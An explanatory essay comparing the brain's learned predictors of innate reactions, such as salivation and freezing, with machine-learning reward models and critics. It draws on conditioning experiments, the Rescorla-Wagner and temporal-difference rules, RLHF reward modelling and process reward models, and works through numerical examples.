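# Are the brain's learned predictors of innate reactions reward models or critics?

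## Innate reactions and the brain areas that learn to predict them

Mammals innately flinch at a blow, freeze at some threats and salivate when food touches the tongue. Genetically specified circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, produce these reactions. Other regions, including parts of the amygdala and the ventral striatum, learn during an animal's life to predict the same reactions and often to trigger them early. In machine learning terms, such a learned predictor could resemble either a reward model or a critic. Engineers fit a reward model to correct answers from outside, then use its output as the reward for training another system. A critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, giving less weight to distant reward, and learns partly from its own later estimates.

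Salivation is the oldest example. When an experimenter puts food into a dog's mouth, saliva flows within 1 to 2 seconds. The sight of food does not have this effect at first, as Pavlov (1927) reported in *Conditioned Reflexes* from experiments by a Dr Zitovich. Zitovich took several puppies from their mother and for a long time fed them only milk. When they were a few months old, he opened their salivary ducts to the outside to measure the flow, and showed them bread and meat. The puppies did not salivate at the sight or smell of these foods until they had eaten them on several occasions.

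Something in the puppies' brains changed over those meals. It may have become a reward model, which learns to copy the innate reaction. Each meal ended with food on the tongue and the salivary circuit running, which supplied the correct answer, or label, for the sight that had come just before. Or it may have become a critic, which learns to estimate how much good lies ahead, with saliva as one effect of a high estimate. A reward model learns only when a label arrives, while a critic can also learn from its own next estimate before any food appears. Both can go wrong where labels are missing or misleading, but a critic can also train itself on its own mistaken estimates.

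### The brain areas

The innate circuits are made up of the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates functions including hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. According to *The Role of Ghrelin, Salivary Secretions, and Dental Care in Eating Disorders*, signals from the mouth travel through the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, to the cells that drive the salivary glands. Those cells also have connections with the hypothalamus and the amygdala, so the wiring exists for a learned command to trigger salivation before signals arrive from the mouth.

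Switching parts of these circuits on or off can trigger innate behaviour. In *A subcortical feeding circuit linking an interoceptive node to jaw movement*, Kosse, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) silenced one group of hypothalamic neurons in mice, and the animals directed eating movements at wooden blocks when no food was around. Fear has similar circuits. In *Chemo- and optogenetic activation of hypothalamic Foxb1-expressing neurons and their terminal endings* (2024), activating another hypothalamic group caused immobility, fast breathing and a slow heartbeat. Those neurons send fibres to the periaqueductal gray, a brainstem area with a well-established role in innate freezing and escape.

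The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in the temporal lobe, sits between the senses and these circuits. In primates, according to Johnson and Grabenhorst (2025) in *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards*, its *basolateral* part receives information from all the senses and stores associations between stimuli and the rewards or punishments that follow them. The basolateral part sends its output to the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the *central* part, which projects to the hypothalamus and brainstem and can thereby trigger bodily reactions. *Emotion, Decision Making, and the Amygdala* (Seymour and Dolan, 2008) explains that the two parts also work in parallel, with the central part handling general approach or avoidance and the basolateral part handling reactions that depend on which outcome is coming. This makes an early account, the "serial model", too simple, because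 it had the basolateral part learn and the central part only carry out the reactions.

The amygdala, best known for its role in fear, is also involved in eating and drinking. Some neurons in the central amygdala respond to food and water and to cues that predict them, as *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* (2025) notes. Lafferty, Wolcott and colleagues (2026) stimulated the fibres that run from the central amygdala to the brainstem, and mice licked, chewed and grasped even with nothing in front of them (*An amygdaloreticular pathway promotes motor programs of ingestion*).

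The closest modern experiment to Zitovich's concerns the stomach, which also prepares for food, by becoming more acidic before a meal. *Isl1+ Central Amygdala Neurons Coordinate Control of the Jaw and Stomach* (Perkins, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this anticipatory change in mice requires a particular group of cells in the central amygdala, and that stimulating those cells is enough to make the stomach more acidic. So the central amygdala sends an anticipatory command, but the experiment doesn't show what kind of training signal taught the cells when to send it.

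The *striatum* is a large structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. The main component of its lower, or ventral, part is the *nucleus accumbens*. *The nucleus accumbens shell* (2024) reports that the inner portion of the nucleus accumbens takes input from the hippocampus, hypothalamus and amygdala. The nucleus accumbens also receives a lot of dopamine, a chemical messenger, from neurons in the midbrain, the uppermost part of the brainstem. *The effect of reward on motor learning* (2024) summarises the standard view that these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and that the cells that receive this signal learn from it.

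### The vocabulary of conditioning

Much of the evidence about these areas comes from *conditioning*, the procedure Pavlov made famous. An *unconditioned stimulus* is an event that triggers a reaction without learning, such as food in the mouth. A *conditioned stimulus* is a cue that means nothing at first but acquires an effect by preceding such an event. Pavlov often used a ticking metronome. The *conditioned response* is the animal's learned reaction to the cue. In one of Pavlov's demonstrations, a trained dog began to salivate 9 seconds after the metronome started and had produced eleven drops by 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips.

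The dog learned when to react, but the reaction itself was innate, and innate reactions can be hard to change. Seymour and Dolan recount an experiment by Hershberger, who put chicks in front of a food cart that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast. Walking towards the cart drove it away and backing off would have brought it closer, but the chicks never learned to back off.

Seymour and Dolan also distinguish two things that an animal gains from conditioning. The first is an early reaction, which may suit a particular outcome, as salivation suits food, or depend only on whether the outcome is good or bad, as approach and withdrawal do. The second is a *value* attached to the cue, which they define as the sum of rewards and punishments to expect from that point on. This value is close to a critic's output, while an early reaction suited to a particular outcome is close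 to what a predictor trained on labels would give. A conditioned animal shows both, so conditioning alone does not favour either reading.

*Extinction* is the fading of a conditioned response when the cue is repeated without the outcome. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, measured it in hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. He had trained them to expect a brief electric shock at the end of three minutes of noise. Frightened rats stop pressing, so he used a ratio that is .50 when the noise does not affect pressing and zero when pressing stops entirely. After 16 pairings of noise and shock, the median ratio was .02. Kamin then played the noise without the shock, and the ratio rose to .33 by the eighth presentation.

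Kamin's main finding was *blocking*: an animal learns little or nothing about a second cue if a first cue already predicts the outcome. He gave one group of rats 16 pairings of noise with shock, then eight in which a light came on together with the noise. When he tested the light alone, the ratio was .45, so the rats barely reacted to it. Rats that had only the eight joint pairings scored .05, which means that the light almost completely stopped them pressing. Another group, which had never seen the light before the test, scored .44, so the eight joint pairings had taught the first group practically nothing about the light.

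Kamin's rats probably failed to learn about the light because it was redundant, as the noise already predicted the shock perfectly. Kamin first guessed that the noise held their attention so firmly that they missed the light, but his own data ruled this out. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 to .15 on the first trial in which the light joined the noise, before anything different had followed it, so the animals had noticed a change. Two further results fit the redundancy explanation. The rats did learn about the light if Kamin extinguished their fear of the noise before the joint pairings began, but the block remained if he extinguished it afterwards. The failure therefore occurred during the joint trials, when nothing unexpected happened. Attention may still play some part, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, mentions results which suggest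 that animals partly learn to ignore redundant cues.

### Terms from machine learning

In *supervised learning*, a program receives examples with labels and adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. For example, a program can learn to sort photographs of cats and dogs if someone has labelled each picture. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner acts, receives a number for how good the result was, called the *reward*, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. It is never given the right answer. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is its *policy*.

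A *prediction error* is the difference between what happened and what the learner predicted. Many learning rules change a predictor in proportion to this error, which explains blocking. The noise already predicted the shock, so the error was near zero and the animal learned almost nothing about the light. Blocking is good evidence that the brain's predictors learn from prediction errors, but so do both reward models and critics. It therefore doesn't show whether the brain compares a prediction with a label, as a reward model does, or with a sum that includes the predictor's own later prediction, as a critic does.

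A learned prediction can also act as a reward. Seymour and Dolan describe animals that first learn that a cue precedes food, then start to press a lever that produces the cue but no food. The cue's learned value is enough to reinforce the action. A reward model would reinforce actions this way, but a critic also trains policies and would have much the same effect here.

### Byrnes's division of the brain

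Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, has combined these pieces into a general account of the brain, which he divides into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and most of the amygdala, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through experience, though genes still specify its learning rules and large-scale wiring. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly hardwired, produces innate reactions by itself, and supplies the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

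Byrnes's central argument is that a genome can wire up some connections in advance but not others. Genes can connect taste receptors on the tongue to the salivary glands, because the receptors are the same in every dog. They cannot connect the glands to the brain's representation of bread, because that representation forms during the dog's life and no gene can specify beforehand which neurons will carry it. Some cells must therefore learn the link. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a large set of these learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that each one predicts one signal of the innate circuits. This fits Pavlov's observation that a dog without cerebral hemispheres can starve with food all around it, because it starts to eat only when food touches its mouth or tongue.

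Some anatomical evidence supports this division. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared regions in recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types by the genes they express. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum hold enormous numbers of neurons but repeat largely the same types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but the greatest variety of types. This is roughly what we would expect if a few general learning circuits repeat many times, while each innate reaction needs purpose-built parts. Chen and Macosko also qualify the word "hardwired", because puberty, body fat and social rank all change the strength of innate drives. They liken this to updating a few variables in a program rather than gradually retraining a network.

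Chen and Macosko took the two-part scheme from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing, so their paper does not independently confirm it. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* presents a related idea, in which the hypothalamus motivates behaviours that educate the forebrain. But the hypothalamus could do that by steering an animal towards useful experience, without sending a label to any predictor. There is also evidence against the claim that the cortex learns "from scratch". Neurons in the visual cortex already prefer edges of a particular orientation in animals that have never seen anything, which looks like wiring that precedes learning. Byrnes can answer that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may train the cortex before the eyes open, but this would make the claim harder to test at birth.

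Byrnes's account is one researcher's synthesis, and neuroscientists have not settled on it. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, calls it remarkable in the magazine Asterisk, but also "far from validated in its details". The details at issue here are among the least certain. A census of cell types can show that the hypothalamus differs from the cortex, but not whether a neuron in the amygdala learned from an innate reaction or from its own next prediction.

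## How a reward model and a critic are trained

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a learning rule, mainly to explain why Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about a light once a noise already predicted the shock. Their rule is also about the simplest way to train a predictor on labels. Reward models for language models use a more elaborate version of it. Critics use the Rescorla-Wagner rule with one extra term, which makes them learn quite differently.

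### The delta rule

After each trial, the prediction moves part of the way towards the label:

change in prediction = learning rate × (label − prediction)

This is the *delta rule*. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one trial moves the prediction toward the label. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a label of 1, a prediction that starts at 0 goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and each trial halves the remaining error. If food follows a cue on only half of the trials, half the labels are 1 and half are 0, and the prediction ends up fluctuating around their average, 0.5.

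Rescorla and Wagner applied the rule to several cues at once. Each cue has its own strength, the prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and the label is the size of the outcome, such as the shock. Every cue present is updated with the same error, and absent cues do not change. This is enough to produce blocking. With a learning rate of 0.2 for each cue and a shock of size 1, the noise has a strength of 0.97 after 16 pairings with the shock, so the error is only 0.03 when the light is added. Over the next eight trials, the light gains about half of that, reaching 0.014. In a rat without the earlier training, the noise and light both start at zero and gain strength equally, so the light reaches 0.49 in the same eight trials.

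Kamin's two groups differed in the same direction and about as sharply. But the fit is looser than it looks, because Rescorla and Wagner never specified how a cue's strength determines behaviour. They assumed only that a stronger cue produces a stronger or more likely response.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) classify the rule as supervised learning. It is essentially the same as a curve-fitting method that the engineers Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The rule works the same way whether the label is a reward or another quantity, such as the amount of saliva that Zitovich's puppies produced.

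### Reward models for language models

Training a language model by reinforcement learning is hard because nobody can write down a formula that scores answers to arbitrary questions. People can judge answers, however, and often find it easier to pick the better of two than to write a good one themselves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, engineers collect people's choices between answers, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

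The method worked on simulated robots and video games before it worked on text. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one that looked better, taking three to five seconds per choice. The researchers used 900 of these choices, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward.

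*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, an early version of the models behind today's chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion adjustable parameters. The engineers removed its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and an answer together.

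A choice between two answers is not a number, so it cannot go into the delta rule as it stands. The missing step comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring item i to item j depends on the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

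To fit the reward model, engineers adjust it so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a *loss*, a number that is high when the model is wrong. For one pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human's choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on these methods, gives an example with two answers. One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer one. Suppose the reward model currently scores the longer answer 1.5 and the shorter one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the shorter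 answer, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to how far the probability of the annotator's choice fell short of 1. The shortfall here is 0.27. If we adjust the two scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.5, the longer answer rises by 0.13 to 1.63 and the shorter one drops to 0.37. The probability of the annotator's choice rises to 0.78. If the annotator had chosen the shorter answer, the shortfall would have been 0.73, and the scores would have moved closer together, to 1.13 and 0.87. This is the delta rule again, with the human's choice as a label of 1 and the model's probability as the prediction. In a real reward model, the correction changes the weights of a neural network, so it also shifts the scores of similar answers that no human has compared.

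Because only the differences between scores matter, adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the InstructGPT team had to choose one. It shifted the scores so that the answers written by its contractors averaged 0. An innate reaction such as salivation does have a natural zero, which is no saliva. A predictor of saliva could learn directly from the amount, without comparisons.

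Reward models often mispredict human choices, but people also disagree with one another. When the InstructGPT team trained reward models on the choices of some contractors, the models predicted those contractors' preferences correctly 72.4 per cent of the time and other contractors' preferences 69.6 per cent of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Much of the models' error may therefore come from disagreement among the people who labelled the data.

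Once the reward model is ready, the language model, which is now the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model gives the finished answer a single score, so no human needs to look at it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) in the early systems, then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the reward model gives a reward only once a summary is complete. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 1, so the reward isn't reduced for coming at the end. They also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts away from the model it started as. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the summary has become, so a summary that training has made ten times more likely loses 2.3β. This keeps the policy's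 summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. But a single score at the end doesn't show which of the policy's words contributed to it, and a critic can help with this.

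### Value and the temporal-difference error

For a state s, the value that a critic estimates is:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The expectation also depends on the policy, so the same state has a higher value for a learner that usually goes on from it to a reward than for one that usually goes elsewhere.

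The obvious way to learn values is to wait until everything has happened, add up the discounted rewards and use the total as the label. Methods that do this are called *Monte Carlo* methods. The formula offers a shortcut, however, because everything after r₁ is just γ times the value of the next state. A critic can therefore use its own estimate for the next state in place of all the rewards it has not seen yet. The difference between this new target and the old estimate is the *temporal-difference* or TD error:

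TD error = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

The critic then updates its estimate much as the delta rule would:

new V(current state) = old V(current state) + learning rate × TD error

LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* presents temporal difference learning as the delta rule plus a term for future rewards. That term, γV(next state), is the critic's own estimate. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping.

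*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. A driver leaves the office expecting the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees that it is raining and expects to need 35 more minutes. The trip takes 43 minutes because she gets stuck behind a truck. The "rewards" are the minutes that pass, undiscounted. A Monte Carlo learner can correct the first estimate only after getting home, when it finds that the estimate was 13 minutes too low. A TD learner can correct it at the car, because the 5 minutes already spent plus the 35 still expected make 40, which is 10 more than first predicted. It doesn't need to know how long the whole trip took, but its correction is only as accurate as the estimate made at the car.

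Bootstrapping also helps when a new route joins a familiar one. If the driver's firm moves to a new building but she still joins the motorway at the same place, her estimate at that junction already reflects many earlier trips. She therefore learns more about the new route from one update based on that estimate than from a single arrival time, which a slow truck might have delayed.

### What the extra term explains about conditioning

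Sutton and Barto developed their TD model of conditioning in the 1980s. It divides each trial into small time steps and can predict any outcome, such as a puff of air to the eye, not just a reward. If γ is 0, the added term disappears and the model becomes nearly the same as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, except that it works with time steps instead of whole trials.

In an experiment Pavlov described, his assistant first trained a dog to salivate to a metronome that signalled food. The assistant then showed the dog a black square, followed by the metronome but no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the sight of the square alone. This is *second-order conditioning*. The delta rule cannot explain it if the label is food, because the label after the square was always 0. In the TD model, the extra term brings the metronome's high value into the target for the square, so the square gains value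 too. If the experiment continues without food, the metronome loses its value in the model, and then the square does too, which matches what usually happens.

Whether this is evidence that the dog's brain bootstraps depends on what the label was. The metronome by itself made the dog salivate, so a predictor trained on saliva rather than food would have received a positive label just after the square. It could have learned about the square with the plain delta rule. But that saliva was a learned reaction, so the label would have come indirectly from the brain's own earlier learning. This is very like bootstrapping, even though the rule has no value term.

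A second result came from testing a prediction that the TD model had already made. In ordinary blocking, the new cue and the old one start together. The model predicts that blocking should fail if the new cue starts earlier, because the animal's prediction then jumps upwards when the old cue comes on, producing a positive TD error while the new cue is already present. The new cue should therefore gain strength, and with further training the old one should lose some. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham found this in 1987 in rabbits that had learned to close an inner eyelid before a puff of air. They noted that other models had considerable difficulty with their data. The experiment supports a TD-like rule for that reflex, but this kind of learning depends mainly on the cerebellum, so the result is not direct evidence about the amygdala or the ventral striatum.

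### Both predictors on the same example

The difference is easiest to see by running both rules on the same short sequence. A learner always passes through states A, B and C in that order. It gets no reward for leaving A or B and a reward of 1 for leaving C, which ends the pass. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at 0.

A predictor of immediate reward can be trained with the delta rule. Its label for each state is the reward that arrives on leaving that state, so the labels are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The predictions for A and B start at 0 and never change. The prediction for C rises to 0.5 on the first pass, 0.75 on the second and 0.875 on the third, and eventually converges to 1. If another learner were trained on these predictions instead of the real reward, the predictor would serve as a reward model.

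The critic updates its estimate for each state as soon as the learner leaves it. Its first three passes go like this:

| Pass | State | Target (reward + 0.9 × next value) | Old value | TD error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | C | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
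| 2 | C | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.101 |
| 3 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | C | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The two predictors have the same estimate for C after every pass, because nothing follows C and the extra term is 0. Their estimates for A and B differ. The reward first affects the critic's estimate for C on the first pass, for B on the second and for A on the third. After ten passes the critic's estimates are about 0.77 for A, 0.89 for B and 1.00 for C, and they converge to 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

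Bootstrapping is slower than Monte Carlo learning here. A Monte Carlo learner would have waited until the end of the first pass, found that the discounted reward from A was 0.81, and moved A's estimate straight to 0.405. The critic needs five passes to get that far. Both methods end at the same values, so an observer couldn't tell from the final estimates alone which one was used, but could tell from the order in which the estimates changed, at least if the critic looks only one step ahead, as it does here.

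### The actor and the critic

The learner described so far makes no choices. An *actor-critic* system adds a policy, called the actor, to the critic. The same TD error trains both. A positive error means the outcome was better than the critic estimated, so the critic raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. A negative error has the opposite effect on both.

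Suppose that at B the learner can go on to C or leave by a side exit that gives nothing, and that it picks each option half the time. The value of C is still 1, but the value of B halves to 0.45, which makes the value of A 0.405. The TD error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = +0.45 if the learner goes on to C, and 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 if it takes the exit. Even before the reward arrives, the actor therefore learns that going to C was the better choice. As the learner chooses C more often, the value of B rises towards 0.9 and the error for choosing C shrinks towards zero.

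The shrinking error signal is useful because an actor trained on errors stops changing when its results match the estimate. According to LibreTexts, a system that learned directly from rewards would keep strengthening skills it had mastered long ago, which could interfere with newer learning.

A value estimate can also serve as a *baseline*, a number that the learning rule subtracts from the result of an action. If one action in a state earns 10 and another earns 12, an actor that learns from the raw totals strengthens whichever action it tries, and strengthens the better one only slightly more. If the critic estimates the state's value at about 11, the actor instead learns from about −1 for the first action and +1 for the second. Sutton and Barto prove that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update to the policy unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Subtracting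 it can reduce the random variation between updates, which often speeds up learning a lot. Sutton and Barto do not call a value estimate a critic if it is used only as a baseline and not for bootstrapping.

The actor should ideally be trained on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The TD error equals the advantage on average if the values are correct, as *Subjective functions* (2025) explains. Incorrect values make the average TD error differ from the advantage, which can push the actor in the wrong direction however much data it collects.

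Combining TD errors from many successive steps can make the actor rely less on the critic. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) does this with a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that determines how much the later errors count. At λ = 0, the actor learns from the one-step TD error alone, which varies little but is biased by any error in the critic's next estimate. At λ = 1, it learns from the actual total of discounted rewards minus the baseline, which varies much more but isn't biased by the critic's errors. Intermediate settings compromise between variance and bias.

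Language models trained with PPO usually have both a reward model and a critic, so the two are easy to compare. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* explains that in each round the policy first writes its answers, and then something such as a reward model or an automatic check of a mathematical result scores them. The critic estimates a value at each *token*, a word or piece of a word. If we leave aside the penalty for drifting, the critic's estimate halfway through an answer forecasts the finished answer's score. A token that raises the forecast gets a positive TD error and becomes more likely, even though the reward model scores only the finished answer.

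The critic can begin as a copy of the reward model. The InstructGPT team started its critic from the reward model's parameters, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did the same. The copy then learned from the rewards that the policy's answers received, while the original stayed fixed and continued to score answers. Some newer methods have no critic. GRPO, for example, compares several answers to the same prompt with one another, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning. It still needs a source of rewards.

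### Fixed and moving targets

Once a human has chosen between two answers, the label stays the same whatever the language model does later. Likewise, in the A-B-C example, the label for leaving C is 1 however often the learner goes there. A learner that rarely visits C gets this label less often, so its predictor may take longer to reach 1, but it is still trained toward that value.

The critic's target changes for two reasons. One is that the policy changes. When the learner in the last example switched from choosing at random to always going on to C, the correct value of B doubled from 0.45 to 0.9 and that of A from 0.405 to 0.81, although no reward had changed. The predictor of immediate reward would have kept predicting 0, 0 and 1 for A, B and C.

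The critic's targets also depend on its own estimates, so its learning lags behind changes in the learner's behavior. Suppose the critic has settled on 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the learner then switches to always taking the side exit at B. The correct values of A and B are now 0. On the next pass, the TD error when the learner leaves A is 0, because 0.9 times the old estimate for B is still 0.81. At B the TD error is −0.9, and the estimate drops to 0.45. A's target falls to 0.405 only on the pass after that, and A's estimate then drops to about 0.61. Until B's estimate is correct, the critic trains A on an outdated value. An error in B's estimate from any other cause would affect A in the same way.

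Engineers sometimes change a reward model during training. As the policy improves, it produces answers unlike those that people compared at the beginning, so it makes sense to collect new comparisons and fit the reward model again. The InstructGPT paper describes this as a cycle that can be repeated, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents it as an option. In the earlier work on robots and games, the reward model and the policy trained at the same time, so the reward for a given action could change during training. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* therefore used reinforcement learning algorithms that could cope with such changes.

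So the reward model's training set can grow, and the policy influences which answers get into it. But each new label comes from a person who chooses between the answers. The reward model's current scores may affect which pairs the person sees, but they are not part of the label. A critic has no such check at A or B in the example, where the only outside input to its target is a reward of 0 and the rest is its own estimate of what comes next.

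## What separates a reward model from a critic

Reward models and critics differ in where their training targets come from, but engineers also build them to look different distances ahead and to do different jobs. The brain raises a further question, because a predictor of flinching or salivation doesn't predict reward at all. In standard systems the answers come as a package:

| Question | Reward model | Critic |
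|---|---|---|
| Where does the training target come from? | Labels from outside | Reward plus its own later estimate |
| How far ahead does the output look? | No further than the item it scores | To all later rewards, discounted |
| What does it predict? | A judgement that will serve as reward | A sum of rewards |
| What is the output for? | Setting what another system learns to pursue | Forecasting how well the learner will do |

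The brain's predictors could combine features of reward models and critics. For example, a group of neurons in the amygdala could learn only from outside labels, as a reward model does, but predict many seconds ahead, as a critic does, so either name would be partly wrong.

The job is the hardest of these to observe, because a reward model and a critic both push the policy towards whatever they score highly. One way to tell them apart is to change the output and see whether the effect lasts. In the learner that passes through states A, B and C and gets a reward of 1 for leaving C, the critic has settled on estimates of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If someone then raises the estimate for B to 1.9, the next step from A to B brings a TD error of 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.81 = +0.9, so an actor would become more likely to repeat that step. But the step from B to C brings an error of 0.9 − 1.9 = −1. With a learning rate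 of 0.5, the estimate for B drops to 1.4, then to 1.15, and eventually returns to 0.9.

Suppose a reward model supplies the rewards, and someone permanently adds 1 to its output for arriving at B. Nothing that happens later corrects the extra reward, so the critic's estimate for A climbs to 1.81 and stays there, and an actor with a choice will go to B even if nothing good follows. An error in the reward therefore changes what the learner ends up pursuing, while an error in the critic's estimate distorts behaviour only until real rewards correct it, provided the learner keeps visiting the states concerned.

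### Looking ahead without bootstrapping

If γ is 0, the critic's target is just the next reward. In the example, the critic would settle on 0, 0 and 1, the same values as the predictor of immediate reward, and only its job would still make it a critic.

*Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (2021) describes γ as the horizon of a prediction, from 0 for the next step to 1 for an infinite future. No value in between marks where a reward model becomes a critic. The estimate for A rises from 0.01 when γ is 0.1 to 0.25 when γ is 0.5 and 0.81 when γ is 0.9.

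It is also unclear what "the next step" means in a brain, because an animal's time is continuous rather than divided into steps like a computer program's. If a cue comes one second before a shock and each step lasts a second, a predictor can learn about the cue with γ at 0. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the predictor has to look ten steps ahead, which requires a higher γ. The same neuron could therefore be assigned a different γ depending on the step length a model uses.

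A predictor can also look far ahead without using its own estimates as targets, as a Monte Carlo learner does. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) writes the Monte Carlo estimate as the average of the totals that followed a state. If the learner takes the side exit at B half the time, the average for B tends towards 0.45, as a bootstrapping critic's estimate does. After eight passes, the Monte Carlo average will typically be off by about 0.16, but errors in other estimates don't affect it.

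This is ordinary supervised learning, since each total is a label calculated without the predictor. The output is still a value and can train an actor, though some researchers would not call the predictor a critic unless it also bootstraps. That definition would make the name depend on the learning rule alone. A neuron that fires well before a reward might likewise have learned from complete outcomes, so its response after learning can't show whether it bootstraps.

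### Reward models that estimate value

Engineers who train language models on mathematics have built a reward model that predicts later outcomes, much as a critic does. A solution has many steps, and a score for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. A *process reward model* therefore scores every step. People can label the steps, but this is expensive and takes skill. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) uses a language model, called the completer, instead of people. From a given step, the completer finishes the solution eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one.

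Wang and colleagues describe two ways to turn these attempts into a label. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of value. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the completer will reach the correct answer from there. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels, which fitted more easily into standard language-model software. Hard labels distort the scale. A step from which the completer succeeds 10 per cent of the time gets a label of 1 in about 57 per cent of cases, and a step with a 50 per cent success rate gets it in more than 99 per cent. But a step with a higher success rate still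 gets a higher label on average, and the label still depends on what happens after the step.

Wang and colleagues then used the model's output as a reward to train the language model Mistral-7B with PPO, so that each step of its solutions received a score. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of fairly simple word problems, rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent when a reward model scored only whole solutions. On MATH, a harder set, accuracy rose from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for whole-solution scores. So this predictor learns from outside labels and predicts later outcomes like a critic, but is used as a reward model.

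Using a value as a reward can change the goal, because rewards are summed over steps. Three steps that each have a 0.9 chance of leading to the right answer earn 2.7 in total without discounting. Six such steps earn 5.4, although the longer solution is no more likely to be right. One remedy is to reward each step with the change in value, so the total depends only on where the solution starts and ends. The problem evidently did little harm in the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, since accuracy improved.

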